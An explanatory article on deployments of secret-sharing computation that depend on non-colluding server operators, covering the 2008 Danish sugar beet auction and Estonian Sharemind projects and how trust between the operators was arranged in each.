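# Real deployments that relied on non-colluding servers and how their trust was arranged

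## What has to be arranged when privacy rests on separate servers

Some computer systems protect personal or commercial data by splitting each item between servers run by different organisations. Each server holds numbers that look random, and only several servers together can turn them back into the data. The servers can still calculate with these numbers, so a browser maker or an auctioneer can obtain a total or a price without reading the individual entries. The idea goes back to the late 1970s. Danish sugar beet growers relied on it for an auction in 2008, and as of 2026 Mozilla uses it to collect statistics from its Firefox browser.

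The usual alternative to separate servers is one central server that collects everything. Jones and Geoghegan (2026) point out in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that raw measurements become a liability for the collector as soon as they arrive, because it has to guard them against a breach and may have to hand them over under a subpoena. They write for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit that runs one half of such divided systems as a service, so they have an interest in the divided design, but the point about subpoenas holds regardless.

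When data is split between servers, no single operator holds all of it, but privacy then depends on the non-collusion assumption. This is the assumption that no set of operators large enough to rebuild the data will have their shares combined, whether by choice, under compulsion or by a common intruder. An operator is the organisation that runs and administers a server, even if another organisation owns the machine. The mathematics guarantees privacy only while the assumption holds, so people have to secure it by other means. Jones and Geoghegan rank finding an independent party willing to run the second server as the hardest part, ahead of speed and expertise.

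### A sum that neither server can read

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces, called shares, so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the value. The simplest kind uses modular addition. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. Three people each hold a private value, such as 1 if a feature crashed and 0 if it did not. The program on each person's device, called the client, draws the first share at random from the 97 numbers and chooses the second so that the two add up to the private value modulo 97.

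| | Private value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First client | 1 | 40 | 58 |
| Second client | 0 | 13 | 84 |
| Third client | 1 | 77 | 21 |
| Total modulo 97 | 2 | 33 | 66 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The totals, 33 and 66, add up to 99, which is 2 on the circle, so two of the three people held a 1.

Server A cannot work out the first client's private value from its own share, 40. If the value is 1, the missing share is 58; if it is 0, the missing share is 57. The client was equally likely to draw 40 in either case, so seeing 40 makes neither value more likely. Server B cannot work out the value either. The client calculated B's share by subtracting a random number from the private value, and the result is just as random. A Boston University lecture, *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, explains this by treating either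 share as the ciphertext of a one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, and the other as the key.

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers compute a result from shares of the inputs without any of them seeing the inputs themselves. Addition is easy because each server adds its own shares without communicating with the others. For anything beyond adding and multiplying by a known constant, the servers have to exchange messages during the computation.

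### Two servers or three

The threshold is the number of shares needed to rebuild the secret. In the sum above, it is two out of two, so an intruder must break into both servers to read the data. It also means that a fire at either server would make the data unrecoverable.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to set the threshold below the number of servers. For a threshold of two, the client hides the value as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, picks the slope at random and gives each server one point on the line. With a value of 1 and a slope of 30, three servers receive 31, 61 and 91. Any two points determine the line and therefore the value. A single point leaves 97 equally likely lines, one for each possible value. For a threshold of *k*, the client uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine. Shamir recommended such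 schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" and gave the example of a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque.

Replicated sharing reaches a threshold of two out of three with plain addition. The client splits a 1 into three parts that add up to it modulo 97, say 40, 30 and 28, and gives the first server 40 and 30, the second 30 and 28, and the third 28 and 40. Every server lacks one part, and any two servers have all three. This duplication makes multiplication easier. To multiply two shared numbers, the servers must multiply every part of one by every part of the other, and each such pair of parts is already together on some server. With two servers and simple additive shares, some pairs are split between the servers, which then need heavier cryptography. The semi-honest protocol in *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an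 Honest Majority* needs only a single bit of communication for each AND gate, the elementary logical step that corresponds to multiplication.

That speed comes with a weaker guarantee. A three-server protocol of this kind needs an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the servers must follow the protocol and keep their shares apart. An attacker can break a three-server system with a threshold of two by compromising any of three pairs of servers, while a two-server system has only one pair. In the draft internet standard for such sums, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) promise that neither of the two servers sees a measurement in the clear as long as at least one of them executes the protocol honestly.

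Systems with the same number of servers can have different thresholds. Sharemind, a system for analysing confidential data, also uses three hosts, the organisations whose machines store the shares. Yet in the example in Sharemind's *Overview*, which adds two people's ages, even two hosts together learn nothing about a stored age. The protocol for computing on the shares may withstand fewer corrupted hosts than the storage does, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

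### How badly a server may behave

Security proofs also state what kind of misconduct they cover. Semi-honest security protects against servers that follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see, while malicious security also protects against servers that depart from the protocol.

The sum in the table has only semi-honest security. If server A reports 34 instead of 33, the published result becomes 3, which is wrong but plausible. The Boston University lecture works through similar tampering and notes that the server can spoil the total but still cannot read anyone's input. In more elaborate protocols, a false message can also reveal private data, so malicious security matters for secrecy as much as for accuracy. Clients can cheat too, for example by sharing a 50 where only 0 or 1 is allowed. Prio, a 2017 scheme for private sums, therefore requires each client to attach a proof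 that its hidden value is valid.

Neither level of security protects against servers that pool their shares. *Prism* (2021), a system for joint queries over several owners' databases, first assumes that the servers do not communicate outside the protocol, and then considers how each one behaves on its own. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on two-server evaluation of decision trees, mentions systems in which all servers jointly prove that they computed correctly. Such a proof can guarantee a correct answer even if every server colludes, but it cannot keep the inputs private, because two operators who hold both shares can always add them together.

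### What collusion covers

A person's privacy depends on whether enough shares of their data end up in one place, which can happen without the conspiracy that the word "collusion" suggests.

The operators may simply agree to collude. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who advertises $100 for every share of a company's secret. With ordinary secret sharing, the company could not prove in court that a server sold its share, because the company knows the shares it gave out and could have fabricated the evidence itself. They designed a form of sharing in which a seller risks leaving proof behind. Their construction needs a threshold of at least four, which rules out the usual two- and three-server systems, and tracing doesn't help if enough servers to meet the threshold collude directly. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and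 Partap, 2025) also addresses groups below the threshold that offer their shares for sale.

Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *More is Merrier*, call the non-collusion assumption "highly susceptible to covert, undetectable collusion" and try to deter such collusion with small rewards and penalties. Their scheme requires many more available servers than any one computation needs, and a deployment run by two or three named organisations does not have these spare servers.

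Court orders can force both operators to hand over their shares, which together reveal the data, even if the operators object. One operator's shares alone are only random numbers. If both operators are in the same country, a single court may be able to issue both orders. A merger can bring the shares together without a court order. If one operator buys the other, the shares that both still keep come under one management, including shares that people submitted years earlier on the understanding that the two firms were separate.

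An intruder may need to break in only once, even when the shares are on separate servers. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who rents virtual machines from several cloud companies and puts one share on each. Because the developer administers all the machines, anyone who steals the developer's credentials can recover every user's secret. A dishonest administrator with the same access could do so without stealing credentials.

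Papers that assume servers won't collude tend to justify the assumption with a short list of reasons. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, quotes a list that Microsoft published in 2011: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' interests, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate. *Prism* adds jurisdictional boundaries and the choice of different clouds. Each reason is sensible but addresses only some of the risks. Conflicting interests make an agreement between the parties less likely but don't protect against a court order. Jurisdictional boundaries may block a court order, but not a thief who has found the same flaw in both servers. None of the reasons comes with a measurement of how often it holds.

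All this is hard to police because none of it requires a departure from the protocol. Server B can answer every message correctly, report its total of 66 and keep a copy of its column. If it passes the copy on a year later, 40 plus 58 still gives 1. The messages, the published result and any accompanying proof look exactly as they would if server B had destroyed its column on the first day. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols, acknowledged in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (RFC Editor, 2024) that technical protocol measures cannot currently guarantee that two parties are not colluding. Even two operators who never deal with each other may both pass information to a third party, who can combine it.

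### Questions to put to a deployment

The protocol cannot guarantee that the servers stay separate, so anyone who sets up or evaluates such a system has to examine the people and organisations around it. Six questions cover most of what they need to check.

1. Who runs each server? The name on the contract matters less than who holds the administrator's credentials. Dauterman and colleagues regard different organisations, on different clouds and different hardware, as a good approximation of independence, and they warn that it costs a great deal of coordination. Some products separate other things. According to *P²RAG*, Signal, the messaging service, spreads one of its systems over secure processors of different makes, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, divides a secret between its own server and the user's device.

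2. Who wrote the software, and who can change it? If both operators install the same release, one flaw or one planted backdoor opens both servers at once. Dauterman and colleagues propose letting users check which code each server runs, but concede that this does not catch a bug in the code itself. Against that they see only separate implementations or formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. They also suggest that for very sensitive uses a developer might give up the ability to push updates.

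3. Who supplies the client and vouches for the keys? The client sees the private value before it splits it, so whoever ships the client can ship one that sends a plain copy elsewhere. The client also has to encrypt each share for the right server. A party that can substitute its own key for the second server's can read both shares on their way, and the two operators may never notice.

4. Who sees the output, and how many people stand behind it? Secret sharing hides the inputs and leaves the result open. Had the total in the table been 3, everyone would have known all three values. An operator who secretly controlled the second and third clients could subtract their 0 and 1 from the published 2 and read off the first person's answer. Geoghegan and colleagues list this kind of manoeuvre, the Sybil attack, among the draft standard's security considerations.

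5. What binds the operators? The Internet Architecture Board recommends contracts that forbid logging and sharing, with audits to check compliance. A contract can also tie together the parties it is supposed to keep apart. During the discussion of the Board's draft, in the thread *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning*, one participant objected that in current deployments the two operators whose separation protects the user have a contract with each other. If one of them pays the other, the payment is a reason to honour the terms and also a reason to oblige the customer.

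6. How long do the operators keep the shares? Old shares are as good as new ones to an intruder or a court, and each further year leaves time for a merger or a second break-in. Shamir noted that the pieces can be replaced from time to time with fresh ones for the same secret, so that a thief who takes one piece this year and another next year cannot combine them. That helps only if the operators really destroy the old pieces. A piece counts as deleted, he wrote, only when its holder has made it inaccessible even to himself.

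## Giving the servers to opposed parties in the Danish sugar beet auction

In January 2008, Danish farmers used MPC to trade the right to grow sugar beets. Three servers took the place of an auctioneer and calculated the price from shares of the farmers' bids. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that bought sugar beets, ran one server. The growers' association Danske Sukkerroedyrkere (DKS) ran another, and SIMAP, a publicly funded research project, ran the third. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues say the auction was, to their knowledge, the first large-scale practical application of MPC. Their paper is the most detailed account of the arrangement, and they belonged to SIMAP, one of the three server operators.

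### Why no single auctioneer would do

A grower's contract with Danisco carried the right and the duty to deliver a certain amount of beets. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Structural agreement concerning sugar beets* (2003), growers could not normally sell these rights to each other, because Danisco and DKS had agreed to keep them tied to the land.

Then the EU cut its support for sugar. *SIMAP kontraktbørs*, an article for Danish agriculture by Bogetoft, Damgaard and colleagues, puts the fall in the beet price at about 40 percent over the four years from 2006. Danisco closed one of its three factories and agreed with DKS to allow freer trade in contracts. Many growers near the closed factory wanted to sell their contracts, while growers with lower costs could still profit from planting more. Until then, buyers and sellers had found each other through newspaper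 advertisements and personal contacts.

SIMAP's economists proposed a double auction. A buyer might offer to take 100 tons at up to 700 kroner a ton, and 300 tons if the price is 400 or less. A seller states the lowest acceptable price for each contract. The auctioneer totals what growers would buy and sell at each possible price, looks for the price at which the two totals match, and lets everyone trade at that price. One grower can hardly move the price, so each does best by bidding what a contract is worth to them. An honest bid therefore shows how profitably a farm grows beets.

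That ruled out Danisco as auctioneer. It regularly renegotiated contracts and prices with the growers, and it could have bargained harder if it knew what each farm earned. Even if Danisco never looked at the bids, fear that it would could have led growers to shade them, which would have distorted the price.

DKS could not run the auction alone either, because Danisco kept the records of how much each grower was entitled to deliver, and some growers had pledged their contracts as security for debts to Danisco. Hiring a consultancy to run it would have been very expensive, and Danisco and DKS would still have had to agree on who could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues thought these negotiations might have stopped the project. They also concede that their solution looked cheap partly because a research team did the work for free.

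Each of the three operators would have lost something from a leak. Danisco needed honest bids to move production to farms that could survive the lower prices. DKS would have weakened its own members in the next price negotiation. SIMAP had no stake in beet prices, but a leak would have ruined its demonstration. Bogetoft and colleagues say that the chance of a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was certainly also a major reason for Danisco and DKS to take part.

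### From a bid to a price

Before the auction, the operators generated three pairs of cryptographic keys. A representative of each organisation stored its private keys on a password-protected USB stick. Danisco Sugar's *Kontraktbørs for sukkerroekontrakter* (2007), a notice to growers, listed the bidding period as 17 December to 7 January. Growers logged in through Danisco's website. A SIMAP web server then sent each grower's computer the public keys and an applet, a small program that runs in the browser.

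The applet turned each bid into 4,000 numbers, one for every possible price, and hid each number by adding three masks to it. Suppose a grower wants 30 tons at a certain price and the masks are 40, 11 and 62. In the arithmetic modulo 97 used earlier, these four numbers add up to 46, and the applet sends 46. (The real system used a prime of 65 binary digits instead of 97.) Each operator's private keys gave it two of the three masks:

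| Operator | Masks it can work out | What remains after it subtracts them from 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Danisco | 11 and 62 | 70, the bid plus 40 |
| DKS | 40 and 62 | 41, the bid plus 11 |
| SIMAP | 40 and 11 | 92, the bid plus 62 |

No operator could read the bid on its own, because each lacked one of the masks. Each server used the masks it had to calculate one point on a straight line, as in Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. The masks for all 4,000 numbers came from three short keys, which the applet encrypted and sent with the bid. The message was therefore only a little longer than the bid, whereas encrypting the shares separately would have tripled its length.

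The three servers were offline during the bidding, and a database stored the encrypted bids. On 14 January 2008, the representatives connected three Dell laptops to the database and to each other over a local network. Each representative inserted a USB stick and typed the password, which started the computation.

Each laptop could add up its shares of supply and demand on its own. To find the price, the laptops first compared total supply and total demand at the middle price on the list. If demand was larger, the right price had to be higher, so they next checked the middle of the upper half. Each comparison halved the range, so about 12 were enough for 4,000 prices. The laptops could reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knows the final price also knows that demand was larger at the prices below it.

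Comparing total demand with total supply was the difficult part, because the laptops had to determine which was larger without revealing either. They calculated shares of 2³² plus demand minus supply. Both totals were smaller than 2³², so the binary digit for 2³² in the result was 1 only if demand was at least as large as supply. To find that digit, the laptops subtracted a random number that no laptop held in full, revealed the difference, and combined it with their shares of the random number.

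The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News, a European computing research magazine. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, reports that the laptops spent most of that time decrypting shares. The auction involved 1,229 growers and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights.

### Choosing "not to know"

The protocol had only semi-honest security, so it gave no guarantee if an operator tampered with its software. Bogetoft and colleagues explain that none of the three operators seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The operators wanted to avoid responsibility for keeping the bids secret, and semi-honest security, in the team's words, let them "choose not to know" the sensitive data. Danisco and DKS could avoid arguing about who might see the bids and when. In the slides *Using Market Design and Cryptography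 to Enable New Business*, Pagter, another member of the team, sums up the remaining security policy as "protect your key".

This argument is more useful to an operator that fears being blamed for a leak than to a grower, because an operator that chooses not to know the bids can change its mind. The bids then stay secret only if both other operators refuse to help it.

Most growers surveyed after the bidding cared about secrecy. When asked whether it was important to keep their bids confidential, 35 percent agreed strongly, 43 percent agreed, 3 percent disagreed, and the rest did not know. Asked about the confidentiality on offer, 86 percent were satisfied. Bogetoft and colleagues warn against reading this as support for MPC, which most farmers would never have heard of. The survey also reached only people who had already decided to bid, so it cannot show how many would have stayed away from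 an auction run by Danisco.

The team also accepted the risk that bidders would cheat. To do so, a bidder would have had to reverse-engineer the applet and write a replacement, and bidders had an interest in an auction that worked. The paper describes a way to check bids for impossible values, but the team left it out because it would have slowed the computation.

In a simpler design, one organisation would have stripped the names from the encrypted bids and shuffled them before a second organisation decrypted them. The team rejected it because the second organisation would still have seen how much growers were willing to buy or sell at every price. Even without names, a monopolist such as Danisco could use that information, for example to decide what to charge for extra processing capacity.

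Another option was a tamper-resistant hardware box that takes in all the bids, calculates the price and reveals nothing else. Bogetoft and colleagues object that the box would still hold every bid in readable form, and that someone would have to install, administer, update and back it up. Danisco and DKS would have had to agree on an administrator they both trusted and on the rules to set, as they would with an ordinary central server. The team thought secure hardware would be more useful in each operator's own server, where it could prevent leaks without giving anyone all the bids.

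The objection is sound, but part of it also applies to the auction, because someone had to write, install and update the software on the three laptops.

### What two of the three could have done

Any two operators could have read every bid using their two USB sticks, the passwords for them and a copy of the database. In the example above, Danisco knows the masks 11 and 62, and either DKS or SIMAP could have told it the missing 40.

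Some descriptions of the auction overstated its protection. The article for Danish agriculture says each operator held one of three key parts that worked only together. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) quotes Peter Bogetoft, one of the economists, as saying that each party need only trust a subset of the participants, "possibly only themselves". MPC can achieve that in principle, but this system did not. Two shares were enough to read a bid, although all three servers had to take part to calculate the price because the protocol needs three shares to multiply.

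Opposed interests protected the growers against collusion by only one of the three possible pairs of operators, DKS and Danisco. These two negotiated the rules of the beet trade together and both wanted the exchange, but DKS had good reason to keep its members' bids from Danisco. SIMAP had no such conflict with either of them, and Copenhagen Business School notes that the researchers developed the application partly in collaboration with Danisco. If Danisco had asked SIMAP for help, the growers would have depended on the researchers' integrity and concern for their reputation. An arrangement like this therefore needs something to prevent collusion within each pair of operators. Estonian IT companies later relied on a similar mix of operators when they let competitors among them host shares of their business figures.

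SIMAP also supplied the applet and the server software, which gave it more power than its one share did. A dishonest programmer could have tampered with the applet or its public keys, and the software on the laptops could have copied the private keys once the representatives typed in their passwords. There is no sign that anyone did so. But Bogetoft and colleagues don't describe any review of the code by Danisco or DKS, and without one the two had to trust SIMAP much as they would have trusted a consultancy. Shared software is a weakness of many later deployments too.

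Bids submitted on paper did not have this protection. Growers who had not registered for Danisco's online service received paper forms and returned them by post. Danisco Sugar asked for the forms as early as possible because someone had to type them in, but it did not say who would do it. Whoever typed them in could read the bids. According to the article for Danish agriculture, most growers bid from their own computers, so this affected only a minority. An operator that wants to promise secrecy to everyone has to plan for people who cannot or will not use the client.

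By design, the laptops also revealed part of the online bids at the end of the computation, namely how much each grower would buy or sell at the final price. Danisco needed these amounts to update the contracts, and DKS needed them to invoice the buyers and pay the sellers. If the price was 500 kroner and a grower bought 100 tons, the operators learned that the grower would pay at least that price, but not how much more. When supply and demand did not match exactly, the laptops also revealed some bids close to the final price to settle the remainder. The Danish article's statement that the bids "remain encrypted forever" is therefore too strong, although the prices at which growers would have changed their decisions stayed hidden.

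The researchers took their detailed timings from separate runs with random bids because they did not want to compute anything from the real bids beyond what they had told the growers. They do not mention a contract that forbade the operators to pool their keys, or say whether anyone destroyed the keys and the database afterwards.

### The auction after 2008

The auction became a regular event. SIMAP's team had already run it a second time when they wrote their paper. At a 2011 meeting at the US standards institute NIST, team member Tomas Toft described successful auctions every year since 2008, according to Pomcor's *Trip Report*. Partisia, an MPC company co-founded by team member Ivan Damgård, says the auction ended in 2015, when it was "no longer needed". Partisia uses the story to advertise its products, but the earlier reports support it at least up to 2011.

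The operators did not all stay the same. By August 2012, Nordic Sugar was the buyer negotiating beet prices with DKS, according to its notice to growers, *Roekontrakt 2013* (2012). Partisia does not say who ran the third server in the later years. If a paid contractor took over from the research project, the growers' protection against the buyer would have depended partly on who paid that contractor.

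## Persuading companies, ministries and a regulator in Estonia

Three years after the Danish auction, an association of Estonian IT companies spread its members' business figures over three servers. Two projects with government data followed, one of which never got beyond a prototype. All three used Sharemind, which the Estonian company Cybernetica develops and sells. Sharemind splits each number into three shares, one per server, and all three are needed to read it. The servers also exchange messages during a computation, and Talviste (2016) explains in *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice* that the data then stays secret only if an intruder controls no more than one server. The protocols have semi-honest security, which assumes that even a compromised server follows the protocol.

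Cybernetica's staff wrote most of the accounts of these projects. Talviste, who built the first application and delivered the software for the 2015 study, writes more frankly about the projects' weaknesses than the company does on its promotional pages.

### Rival companies as hosts, with one administrator

The association, known as ITL, wanted to follow the state of its industry. The government's annual figures were more than half a year old when they came out, so ITL decided to collect figures such as staff numbers and exports from its members twice a year, and profits and labour costs once a year. Its board would have removed the names, sorted each set of figures separately and circulated the lists. But the board consisted of the heads of competing companies, so members would have had to show their finances to rivals.

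In *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*, Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson describe the system ITL used instead in 2011. Members typed their figures into a form on ITL's website. A script in the browser split the figures into shares and sent them to servers run by three ITL members, Microlink, Zone Media and Cybernetica. The servers sorted each set of figures without access to the actual values and sent the sorted lists to the board.

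The three hosts were submitting their own figures and wanted to keep them private. They also stood to gain from the results and knew how to run a server. Microlink and Zone Media both sold hosting services, and Cybernetica's *Staying ahead in business* says that being competitors made them "perfect for fulfilling Sharemind's privacy assumption".

A single administrator set up all three servers and ran the computations, because the companies lent the machines for free and wanted as little work as possible. This gave Cybernetica administrative access to the other two companies' servers. In 2015 Talviste conceded that the administrator could have reconstructed the original figures. The rivalry between Microlink and Zone Media protected members against collusion between those two firms, but not against Cybernetica or anyone who stole the administrator's password. Bogdanov and colleagues write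 that in future deployments each owner should maintain its own server.

The finished lists also contained every figure that members had submitted. Because the servers sorted each list separately, the board could not match a company's profit to its staff numbers by their position in the lists. A board member who knew which company was the largest employer could still find its staff figure at the end of the list.

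Twelve companies answered a survey during the second round. Eight had read the explanation of the security measures, and about half said these measures were the reason they had submitted their data. Eight were willing to provide more data, such as average salaries. The survey is small and includes only companies that took part, but it suggests that a clear explanation can persuade companies to contribute. It doesn't show whether the servers were really separate.

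The hosts were not bound by any contract. Talviste adds that the Danish operators had no contract about the computation either, and that both projects relied on personal relationships.

ITL stopped using the system after two rounds in 2011. Talviste's two accounts give different reasons. In the earlier account, the board no longer felt it needed the extra privacy and moved to a more open way of collecting figures. In the later account, a board member explains that at most 18 of the 70 members were similar enough to compare, and not all of those had taken part.

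### A tax authority that wanted to keep its methods to itself

The second project began with the Estonian president's veto of a tax law that parliament had passed in 2013. The Tax and Customs Board estimated that the country was losing over 220 million euros a year in unpaid value-added tax (VAT). The law required companies to report their invoices for every business partner with whom they traded more than 1,000 euros in a month, so that the board could compare what sellers and buyers reported. Traders objected to the extra work and feared that a tax officer might copy the database before leaving for a private company. The president's objections included the creation of "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

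Cybernetica offered to show that the tax board could find fraud without such a database. According to *Sharemind*, a set of slides by Siim, one of the company's researchers, the tax board was worried enough after the veto to listen. It also helped that Cybernetica had won the contract to build the ordinary invoice system.

*How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, explains how the prototype worked. If a seller reports invoices of 5,000 euros to a buyer, and the buyer reports purchases of 8,000 euros from that seller, the servers mark the mismatch as a risk because the buyer may be claiming back tax that nobody paid. They also look for companies whose listed invoices cover too little of their declared sales, and for companies that trade with a risky partner. According to a technical report by Cybernetica (2014), the tax board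 would have learned the identity only of companies whose risk score exceeded a threshold.

The tax board and the Estonian Traders Association were to run one server each. The tax board had a legal duty to keep the data secret, and the association's members owned the data. For the third server, Bogdanov and colleagues proposed a government agency under the Ministry of Justice that maintains official registers. This would have weakened the traders' position, because two servers together can break secrecy during a computation, and the companies would have depended on one state body refusing to help another. Siim's slides list a watchdog NGO instead of the agency, which would have left the state with only one server.

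Cybernetica estimated that the system would need ten days to process a month's 50 million transactions, on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The tax board didn't mind the price but pointed out that its existing analysis took three days. Later, speed was no longer much of an objection. Siim reports that a test with 100 million transactions took under three hours and cost $126 on rented Amazon machines in one region, and took about five hours on machines spread over two European regions. Siim notes that a real deployment should use three different clouds rather than Amazon alone.

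The tax board's other objection was harder to meet. Every host has to install the program that the servers run together, so the tax board would have had to show its fraud-detection methods to the other hosts, including an association of the companies it was examining. The companies' main protection was the ability to inspect and refuse a computation, and the tax board's analysts did not want to grant it. The director general liked the idea of more openness towards taxpayers, but said it would take major changes in how the tax board worked.

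Meanwhile, the president let through a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare. The tax board went ahead with a system that stored the invoices unencrypted.

### Linking tax records to students

The third project did run on real government data. Of the students who enrolled in Estonian IT courses between 2006 and 2012, 43 percent had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that companies were hiring students too early. To check, statisticians at the Estonian Center for Applied Research (CentAR) needed to know what each student had studied and when each had worked. The Ministry of Education and Research had the study records and the tax board had the employment records, but data protection law and tax secrecy stopped them from pooling the records.

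The tax board's usual solution was to group people so that no individual could be recognised. The education ministry would give the statisticians records without names, and the statisticians would group students with the same characteristics. The tax board would then attach the incomes for each group in random order, leaving out any group with fewer than three people. Leaving out small groups removes unusual students, who may matter most in a study of why people drop out.

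CentAR also ran the study this way, as a comparison. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) reports that this version lost 10 to 30 percent of the students, depending on the group, and that the estimates of how many students worked were off by 4 to 13 percent. Had the statisticians also applied the rule to the tax data, as the data owners first wanted, they would have lost 84 to 97 percent. In an earlier test, described in Bogdanov's *Smarter decisions with no privacy breaches*, the method removed 54 percent of master's students and 78 percent of PhD students.

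With Sharemind, the statisticians could include everyone. The education ministry uploaded shares of 623,361 records, and the tax board uploaded shares of about 10.5 million. The Estonian Information System Authority, the Ministry of Finance's IT centre and Cybernetica each hosted a server in their own data centre. The results undercut the universities' theory, at least for bachelor's students, because those in IT did not work more than those in other subjects.

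The figures were exact partly because the team chose not to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a result reveals about one person. The analysis tool did not calculate statistics for groups below a minimum size, and the hosts were to allow only the queries in the study plan. Talviste admits that an analyst might still have learned something about one student by comparing two large groups that differed only in that student.

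### Convincing the regulator and the tax board

The tax board would not release any data until the project had applied to the Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's privacy regulator. The team sent a list of the data, a description of the security measures, a chart of who would do what, and a memo explaining secret sharing. The inspectorate also asked for a meeting. In January 2014 it replied that the project did not need its permission. It regarded secret sharing as a form of encryption and concluded that the hosts would not be processing personal data as long as the only output was statistical summaries. Talviste adds that each host still had to protect its shares with adequate physical and organisational measures.

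The decision depended on this particular design. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later agreed with the decision, but warned that someone would have to check each new study plan, because the same servers could also be used to publish a person's record.

Tax secrecy was a separate obstacle, and a memo was not enough for the tax board. In November 2014 Cybernetica gave its source code to the Finance Ministry's IT centre, which processes the tax board's data. The centre found the code well engineered but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers having reviewed it. Siim calls this a code audit, but according to Talviste the centre considered it a code review "and not a full audit". The centre also tested the whole system with invented data, and Cybernetica showed the tax board's oversight department what an analyst would be able to see. The tax board's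 internal control department agreed to release the real records only after these tests and once the contracts were ready.

### What the contracts required

The regulator's answer did not settle who was responsible for what, and the participants asked for written agreements. Talviste believes the agreement between the education ministry and the hosts was the first contract to support an MPC deployment.

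| Agreement | Parties | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Source code licence and non-disclosure agreement | Cybernetica, Finance Ministry's IT centre | The centre could review the code but had to keep it confidential |
| Hosting agreement | Education ministry, the three hosts | The hosts had to provide servers, compute only the permitted functions, refrain from colluding or revealing personal data, and delete their shares by an agreed date |
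| Analysis agreement | CentAR, education ministry, tax board | CentAR could use the data only for the study and must not try to extract individual records; the agreement also governed personal data passing between the ministry and the tax board |

The education ministry asked for the hosting agreement because it had no server of its own. The tax board was in a stronger position because the IT centre that looked after its data was one of the three hosts. The centre could stop the study at any time by switching off its server, since the other two hosts could not continue without it.

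The last clause in the table was necessary because one step took place outside MPC. The education ministry sent the tax board a list of the students' ID numbers so that the tax board would upload only their records, not every taxpayer's. The list was ordinary personal data, and it told the tax board who was in the study. Bogdanov and colleagues say that the servers could have made the selection with MPC, but that the project was already difficult enough. Cybernetica's general counsel, Siil (2017), overlooks the list in the presentation *Sharemind*, which claims that the data never existed unencrypted outside its source.

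On 30 June 2015, a day before the contract's deletion deadline, the team noticed that some graphs looked wrong and assumed that two labels had been swapped. The hosts shut down their servers and deleted the shares as agreed. Soon afterwards the team found that the error was in the code for whether a student had graduated, quit or was still studying. By then nobody could repeat the calculations, and only about half of the 52 planned graphs were usable. A similar deletion clause would be safer if it left time to check the results first.

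Cybernetica could not verify that the other hosts had deleted their shares. Talviste argues that Cybernetica's own deletion was enough, because reading the stored data required all three hosts' shares. But this holds only if nobody had kept both the messages from the computation and another host's shares.

### How separate the three hosts were

Unlike in the ITL project, each host administered its own server, and the statisticians noticed. Their internet connection often failed during long calculations, which forced the hosts to restart all three servers about 25 times. One restart could take a whole working day, because three organisations had to act. Preparing the data took 385 hours of computing in total. To speed it up, Cybernetica moved its server from Tartu to Tallinn, nearer to the other two, though not into the same building. (Better algorithms later cut the slowest part from 345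 hours to 5, according to Siim, which removes much of the reason to keep servers close together.)

The ownership of the servers is less reassuring. Two of the three hosts belonged to the Estonian state, and any two hosts could break secrecy during a computation by colluding. One of the state hosts, the IT centre, came under the ministry that also oversees the tax board. It already handled the tax records in readable form, so it lacked only the education data. No host represented the students. The government could have put pressure on both state bodies, and they had no conflict with each other like the one that kept the Danish growers' association from sharing bids with the sugar company.

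Having two state hosts mattered less than it would have in Denmark, because the state already held both databases and could have combined them, in breach of its own laws, without the shares. The arrangement protected students against narrower risks. Unlike in the comparison study, the statisticians never received a linked database that they could lose or misuse. The education ministry also did not see anyone's income. Two state hosts were defensible for these purposes, but would not be for data that people want to keep from the state.

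Cybernetica's role was the larger weakness. It ran one of the three servers and had written the software for the other two, as well as the program that split the data and the tool that displayed the results. At first the IT centre compiled the reviewed source code and passed the programs to the Information System Authority. Before the real data arrived, the centre asked Cybernetica to take over, and from then on all the participants used programs that Cybernetica had compiled. The centre could still follow changes in the source code, but this would not have shown whether the compiled programs contained anything else. A dishonest employee at Cybernetica could have compromised all three servers with one update, and the education ministry's only remedy would have been the contract with the hosts.

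The participants exchanged their public keys by ordinary e-mail, where an attacker could have replaced them. To guard against this, all the representatives except the education ministry's signed the keys with their national ID cards.

### What changed in the next study

In 2016 and 2017 CentAR used Sharemind again, to find out how many pupils with special educational needs had found work after school. The records came from the same ministry and tax board. In a letter of August 2016, quoted by Siil, the inspectorate again required no permission but set two conditions. The data owners must not exchange personal data before uploading it, and the researchers must not receive identifiable data at any stage. The first condition ruled out sending a list of ID numbers, as the education ministry had done in the earlier study, so Cybernetica developed a way to link the sample inside Sharemind.

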